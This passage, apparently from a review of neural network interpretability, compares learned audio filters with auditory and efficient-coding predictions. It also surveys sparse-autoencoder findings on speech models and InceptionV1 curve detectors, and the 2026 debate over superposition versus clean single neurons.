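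Zeghidour and colleagues trained LEAF, whose filters start on the mel scale, on eight tasks, including birdsong detection and language identification. It reached an average accuracy of 76.9%, against 73.9% for log-mel features. Most of the gain came from the last step, learned normalization. Fixed mel filters followed by learned normalization reached 76.0% or 76.4%, depending on the version, and learning the filters as well added between 0 and 0.9 points.

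The filters' centre frequencies were still close to the mel scale after training on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips. They differed mainly at the ends of the range. The lowest filter, for example, was centred near 60 Hz instead of 100 Hz. Zeghidour and colleagues took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

LEAF's formula restricts its filters to Gabor functions, which are band-pass, so its results cannot show that networks learn band-pass filters. When Zeghidour and colleagues trained every filter weight freely, again starting from mel-scale filters, the filters became spiky and spread widely over the spectrum. They considered such filters prone to overfitting. The Gabor constraint therefore partly explains why LEAF's filters stayed smooth and changed little during training.

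### Filters that stay where they start

If the mel scale were the best solution, training should reach it from other starting points too. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, using a 40-filter version of LEAF. They compared four starting points: two scales based on human hearing (mel and the similar bark scale), a linear scale with evenly spaced filters of equal bandwidth, and a random start. The tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species.

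To measure how far each filter moved, they treated its frequency response as a probability distribution and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the responses before and after training:

D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with M = (P + Q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. Shifting a Gaussian response by one standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.40. The same shift in hertz therefore gives a larger distance for a narrow filter than for a wide one.

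| Start | Speech: mean distance | Speech: F1, fixed and learned | Birds: mean distance | Birds: accuracy, fixed and learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841, 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6%, 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826, 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4%, 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834, 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8%, 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802, 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1%, 71.5% |

F1 is an accuracy score that accounts for both missed speech and false alarms. "Fixed" means the filters kept their starting values while the rest of the network learned.

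In the speech task, the linear filters moved by the equivalent of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Filters moved further in the bird task, but only the random bank's overall arrangement changed much, becoming more like that of the linear bank. Starting from the linear bank gave the best learned filters in both tasks, although earlier work had considered it a poor choice for both. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the optimization had failed, because a working method should have brought all four banks to similarly good filters.

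One possible cause is that a narrow filter barely responds to sound outside its band, so gradient descent gets little information about better positions further away. Another is that later layers can compensate for the filters, as they did in some image networks with frozen random filters. The second explanation fits the speech task scores of the three orderly banks, which ended within 0.004 of one another, but not the lower score of the random bank.

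These results show why a match with auditory filters means little when training began with auditory filters. By the usual formula, the width of a mel band centered at frequency f is proportional to f + 700 Hz, so it grows 2.8-fold between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. Bandwidth in the linear bank is constant, and efficient coding predicts 1.4-fold growth over the same range. Both banks stayed near their starting points after training on the same speech, so their final bandwidths mostly reflect the engineer's choice of starting filters.

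How far filters move from their starting point can depend on the training objective. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained LEAF on AudioSet both with labels and with a self-supervised method that trains it to recognize when two segments come from the same clip. The centre frequencies stayed close to their initial scale when LEAF was trained with labels, but self-supervised training moved them much further from the mel scale, and filters that started at random ended with nearly linear spacing.

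That linear spacing is weak evidence too, because frequencies drawn uniformly at random lie close to a straight line when sorted. Self-supervised networks with random starts later recognized spoken commands slightly better than those with a mel start (76.1% and 75.8% against 75.0%), but the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 3.3 points. When the networks were trained with labels, the mel start gave better results.

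### Starting from random weights

Starting from random weights is more informative when every weight of a filter can vary. Random weights do not form a band-pass filter, so any that appears must have come from training.

Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, compared two front ends in a speech recognizer trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. The first had 150 filters of 160 samples (10 ms). Most became band-pass filters with unevenly spaced centre frequencies and wider bands at higher frequencies, much like a gammatone bank. Some had no clear band, but these mattered little, since switching off the 20 least selective filters did not change the error rate. Switching off the five most selective filters clearly raised it.

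The second front end came from wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings by identifying hidden stretches of sound. Most of its first-layer filters also became band-pass, but their bands were wide and their centre frequencies were spaced almost linearly. About 14% of the filters responded most at 0 Hz and 10% at 8,000 Hz, the two ends of the frequency range. Several filters had more than one band.

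Filter length probably explains much of the difference. The wav2vec filters cover only 10 samples, or 0.625 ms, which is too short to separate tones much less than 1,600 Hz apart, so later layers have to make finer distinctions. When Vieting and colleagues tested the whole wav2vec front end with pure tones, its frequencies were spaced less linearly than those of the 10-sample filters.

The first-layer filters of a wav2vec front end looked very similar whether it was pretrained with self-supervision or trained from scratch to recognize speech. Both versions were trained on the same audiobooks, so this comparison does not show how the filters depend on the training sounds.

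The front end with longer filters still had some auditory assumptions built in, because its layers and compression step imitated gammatone features. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) replaced these with ordinary convolutional layers and ReLUs. The first layer, with 128 randomly initialized filters of 16 ms, still learned a bank similar to gammatones. Unlike in the two earlier front ends, neighbouring filters also formed runs of rising or falling frequency, probably because the next layer combines only adjacent channels.

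In a version with 80 filters, the word error rate on the harder test recordings was 5.9% whether the filters started out random, started as gammatones, or stayed fixed as gammatones. Log-mel features gave 5.6%. Recognition accuracy therefore does not show which filters suit speech best. The results do show that band-pass filters can emerge from training on speech even when the filters start out random, and in the 2023 comparison the longer filters also had bandwidths that grew with frequency. But the researchers compared the filter banks by plotting them, without fitting a slope, so it remains unclear whether bandwidth grows at the rate efficient coding predicts.

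### Different training sounds

The study by Lee and colleagues comes closest to a comparison across types of sound. They trained nearly identical networks on music, spoken commands, and traffic and warning sounds, all at 16,000 samples per second. The first filters were only three samples long, too short to have a clear frequency band, so for each unit in each layer, Lee and colleagues started with 729 samples of noise and adjusted them until the unit responded as strongly as possible.

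In all three networks, the preferred frequencies were spaced roughly logarithmically. The music network had more units with low preferred frequencies than the speech network. The units in the network trained on traffic and warning sounds had simpler patterns and were concentrated at low frequencies. The networks were trained on different tasks as well as different sounds, so either could have caused these differences. Lee and colleagues also compared only frequencies, not bandwidths.

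Work on single kinds of sound also suggests that filters follow the frequencies in the recordings. *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016) found that most first-layer filters in a network for environmental sounds were centred below 2,500 Hz. *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis* (2025) found that networks trained on marmoset calls, which are mostly above 8,000 Hz, gave weight to frequencies around 10,000 Hz and above when the sampling rate allowed it. The frequencies these networks emphasised also differed between tasks.

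No study appears to have compared bandwidth slopes in the same randomly initialized network after training it separately on environmental sounds, animal calls and speech. The part of the prediction most specific to efficient coding is therefore untested.

### Sparse autoencoders on speech models

Frequency responses describe the first layer but not the features deeper in a network. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) looked for those deeper features with sparse autoencoders. They studied HuBERT, a self-supervised model that takes waveforms, and Whisper, a speech recognizer that takes log-mel features. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of the 12 encoder layers in each model, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound.

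Some features responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes. Others responded to whispering, and the best whispering feature reached an F1 of 0.6. Two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer marked the beginning and end of speech. Młynarski and McDermott's model of natural sounds had represented both events with a single unit. A captioning model labelled other features as ringing alarms, chirping birds or guitar playing. Aparin and colleagues found no single feature that reliably detected animal sounds or breathing.

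About 50 of the 6,144 features (0.8%) were active in each short frame of sound. This is very sparse by the standards of the toy model of superposition, but Aparin and colleagues set the number through their method, a variant of TopK, rather than measuring it. They tried several values and chose 50 after weighing sparsity against reconstruction error.

The features also varied between training runs. Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each layer from a different random start and counted how many features closely matched one in the other autoencoder, meaning that the two were active at largely the same times. In HuBERT, 7% of the first layer's features had a match, compared with 70% of the tenth layer's and 51% of the last layer's. Only 3% of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a match in Whisper's.

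The features also do not look independent. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter A from one model's activity. Erasing information about a speaker's accent took about 2,000. If many features carry information about the same letter or accent, they must tend to vary together across recordings.

Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses sound and reconstructs it, but left it out because its features were not sparse enough, though they give no figures. Of the three models, EnCodec has the task closest to that of the original sparse codes for sound, so results from the two speech models alone may make audio features look sparser than they are.

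## Features beyond the first layer in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional classifier from 2014, trained on ImageNet, and one of the most closely studied image networks. A neuron here means one filter and its ReLU. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the network's neurons respond to something a person can understand, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the weights between neurons show how the network builds one feature from others. ICA predicts many of the first-layer filters in image classifiers. The next four layers of InceptionV1 show how far the statistics of photographs can account for later features.

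### An inventory of five layers

The same group sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families by hand, using each neuron's weights and the images that activate it. They spent only a few minutes on some neurons, and they regard many of the families as categories of convenience.

| Layer | Features that appear there |
|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
| 2 (conv2d1) | Complex Gabor neurons, low-frequency patterns |
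| 3 (conv2d2) | Lines (about 25% of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | Larger curves, high-low frequency detectors, small circles, triangles |
| 5 (mixed3b) | Full curve detectors, object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude small heads |

Most first-layer neurons are Gabor filters or colour contrasts, as in every other image network the group had examined. InceptionV1's versions are messier than usual, perhaps because the training methods of 2014 let too little of the error signal reach the early layers. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. Unlike an ICA coefficient, a ReLU's output can't be negative, so representing the same edge with its bright and dark sides swapped takes a second neuron.

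Complex Gabor neurons in the second layer add up the responses of pairs of first-layer neurons whose filters differ only in sign. If r is the response of the linear filter, a pair gives ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|, which stays the same when light and dark are swapped. Adding a second pair, with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, removes most of the dependence on exact position. For a grating with phase φ, the two pairs together give |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which varies only between 1 and 1.41, while a single neuron's response varies between 0 and 1.

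High-low frequency detectors in the fourth layer surprised Olah and colleagues. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse, smooth patterns on the other. They seem to help find the outlines of objects, especially against a blurred background. The fifth layer combines them with changes in colour and other cues to detect boundaries, mostly regardless of which side has the finer detail.

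### How the network assembles a curve detector

The curve detectors in the fifth layer respond to curved lines and borders with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

An early curve detector connects to a full one through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, so the full detector responds to a short tangent piece at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. Full detectors at other angles have the same arrangement of weights, rotated.

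A simplified version shows why such a neuron does not respond to straight lines. Suppose the neuron has a bias of −2 and takes input from five early detectors spaced along the arc, each tangent to the arc at its position and each with a weight of 1. A matching curve excites all five and gives 5 − 2 = 3. A straight line that touches the middle of the arc might excite two, which gives 2 − 2 = 0.

Olah and colleagues checked the selectivity of these neurons in several ways. Images optimized to excite a curve detector showed curves, and so did the ImageNet photographs that excited it most. Artificial curves excited it only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly. When the researchers slowly rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. They also set all the weights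 of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and this version behaved much like the original.

The last test is especially useful because it checks the explanation as well as the response. None of the tests rules out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neuron. The original neurons also have many small weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

### What image statistics predict for a second stage

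The sizes of edge responses to photographs rise and fall together, a clear dependence that a second layer can use. Topographic ICA, the method of Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, places filters next to each other if their squared responses rise together. When it is trained on photographs, neighbouring filters share a position, orientation and frequency but differ in phase. Pooling over these neighbours gives almost exactly the complex Gabor neurons of InceptionV1's second layer.

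High-low frequency detectors also have a counterpart in models of natural images. Some of Karklin and Lewicki's patterns of shared variance contrasted one side of the patch with the other, and some contrasted coarse with fine scales. A high-low frequency detector combines these two contrasts. Zoran and Weiss's mixture learned boundaries between different textures, and these boundaries mostly fell on the borders of objects. High-low frequency detectors suit photographs in which sharp objects cover part of a blurred background, though they seem an odd guess about what a classifier needs.

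The relevant statistic for curves is how contours continue. Two edges 20 pixels apart along an arc with a radius of 60 pixels differ in orientation by 20/60 of a radian, or 19 degrees. Smooth outlines therefore tend to activate neighbouring edge filters with nearly parallel orientations together, and Schwartz and Simoncelli's fitted weights were larger for parallel neighbours. But their model uses this dependence to suppress a response that its neighbours predict, whereas a curve detector adds the predictable responses together, so the statistics don't determine what a network should do with edges that belong together. The match is also only qualitative, because none of these models predicts how many curve detectors a layer should have or what radius they should prefer.

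Other neurons are harder to derive from edges. The fifth layer contains detectors for parting fur, built from simpler fur detectors whose directions converge. It also has crude head detectors and a neuron that seems to respond to whiskers pointing left. The classification task is an obvious explanation, because ImageNet has many classes of dogs. Another possible explanation is that the images contain a lot of fur, which a network might learn to represent even without labels. Chowers and Weiss separated the labels from the images by assigning random classes, but they analysed only the first layer.

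Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, which suggests that curves depend less on the particular classes. When Asano and colleagues trained on a single photograph, the gap between this and training with labels also widened from layer to layer. Both results fit a gradual change from features that reflect general image statistics to features that depend on the image collection and the task.

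### The missing curve detectors

Some neurons did not fit any family. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and suspected that superposition was the cause. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which apply sparse coding to a layer's activity.

Gorton trained one autoencoder on each of the five layers, with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The dictionaries had twice as many features as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in the last two. The data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, and training stopped after each autoencoder had processed 5 billion activity vectors.

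Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, produce little activity. Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activity to save computation. This sampling affects any estimate of how rare a feature is. In the earlier scale mixture with a scale of 1 or 3, it would draw the high scale three times as often as the low one, although both are equally common.

The fourth and fifth layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton used only the 3 by 3 branch of the fourth layer and the 5 by 5 branch of the fifth, where most of the known curve detectors are. In the fifth layer, some of the learned features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to artificial curves at several orientations that no curve neuron covered.

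The autoencoders also separated mixed neurons. One neuron in the second layer had not fit any category, and its features included brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A fifth-layer neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without claiming to have measured how common they are. In a later test on the whole fifth layer, the most localized feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, while many others were spread over several branches. Autoencoders restricted to one branch therefore miss some features.

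### What the sparsity penalty contributes

The extra curve detectors show that the branch holds information about orientation that its known curve neurons do not reveal individually. Superposition would explain this, but so would features that are rotated relative to the neurons. In the example with two coins, each whitened coordinate mixes both coins, although there are only two features in two dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) also lists rotation as a cause of polysemantic neurons separate from superposition. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, and the size of Gorton's dictionary cannot establish that there are more, because the researcher chooses that size.

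The penalty can also affect which features appear. One fifth-layer neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

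A small example shows how the penalty alone could do this. Suppose one neuron responds to both curves and two others respond to one curve each. The left curve produces the activity (1, 1, 0) and the right curve produces (1, 0, 1). A dictionary of the three individual neurons describes either curve exactly, using two coefficients of 1 that total 2. A dictionary with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 1)/√2 is also exact but needs only one coefficient of √2 (about 1.41). A stronger penalty favours the second dictionary, whether or not later layers use the double-curve neuron as a unit.

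Gorton's result is therefore compatible with superposition but does not establish it. The artificial curves do provide evidence that the single-curve features respond to single curves. Finding out which description the network uses would require examining what later layers do with the left and right curves. Training the same autoencoder on InceptionV1 with random weights would also be a useful control, because sparse structure in photographs might persist through a random network.

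Bereska and colleagues tried to count features without relying on the size of the dictionary. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and dividing F by the number of neurons measures superposition. Four features with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 3.6 effective features, or 1.8 per neuron in a layer with two neurons. In toy models, where the truth is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. But for a real network, it still depends on which features the autoencoder finds.

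They applied the measure to small networks, including convolutional ones and ResNet18, trained on pictures of digits, clothes and common objects. Adversarial training, which makes small changes to the images to provoke errors, increased the number of effective features when the task was easy for the network and reduced it when the task was hard. The number of features in a layer therefore depends on the training and the network's capacity, and cannot be determined from image statistics alone.

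### Later layers and vision transformers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders had 16 times as many features as neurons and kept the 32 largest coefficients, so the researcher again chose the number of active features. The 5 by 5 branches had features for complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, followed in later layers by features for animals in particular poses and then for particular kinds of dog. Colour features were concentrated in a 1 by 1 branch.

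In these later layers, ImageNet's classes are a better guide to the features than edge statistics are. However, Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full inventory, and trained on the ten most active positions in each photograph, which favours animals and other prominent objects over backgrounds.

Vision transformers, which differ in design from InceptionV1, also represent curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim et al.) used sparse autoencoders to study 6,600 features across all layers of these networks. The features progressed from simple patterns to objects and their meanings, and some were specialized for curves or for positions in the image. This makes it less likely that curve detectors are specific to convolution, although sparse autoencoders favor sparse features in either kind of network.

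### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes them to problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After design changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% were, with the same network size and training data. The result held for versions that differed in size by a factor of 300.

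The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues wrote that no subtle common feature explained these responses. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, superposition would not be needed to explain the neuron, which would be more like the curve and corner detectors in early layers than a mixture of object detectors.

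Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. The toy model with independent features does not predict this. Kinds of car share wheels, windows and outlines, so they excite many of the same earlier neurons and are poorly described as independent. In the toy model, features that switched on together also merged when space was short.

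This does not settle what Gorton found, because Cammarata's percentages are for the last layer and the missing curve detectors are in the fifth. But the messy filters in the first layer suggest that poor training may have affected the early layers too. Repeating Gorton's test on the improved networks would show whether their curve neurons still leave gaps.

The other recent evidence for clean neurons comes from language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for including weak activations.

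*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one concept, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

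Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each piece of text. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. As with the coefficients of photographs, these activations were small rather than zero, but here the small values had little effect on the result. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

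That figure does not hold for language models in general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each piece of text grew about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore use a smaller share of its neurons and still have far more active neurons to explain.

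The news summary also reports doubts about Cammarata's wider conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Naming what a neuron responds to is only part of explaining a network, and Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.
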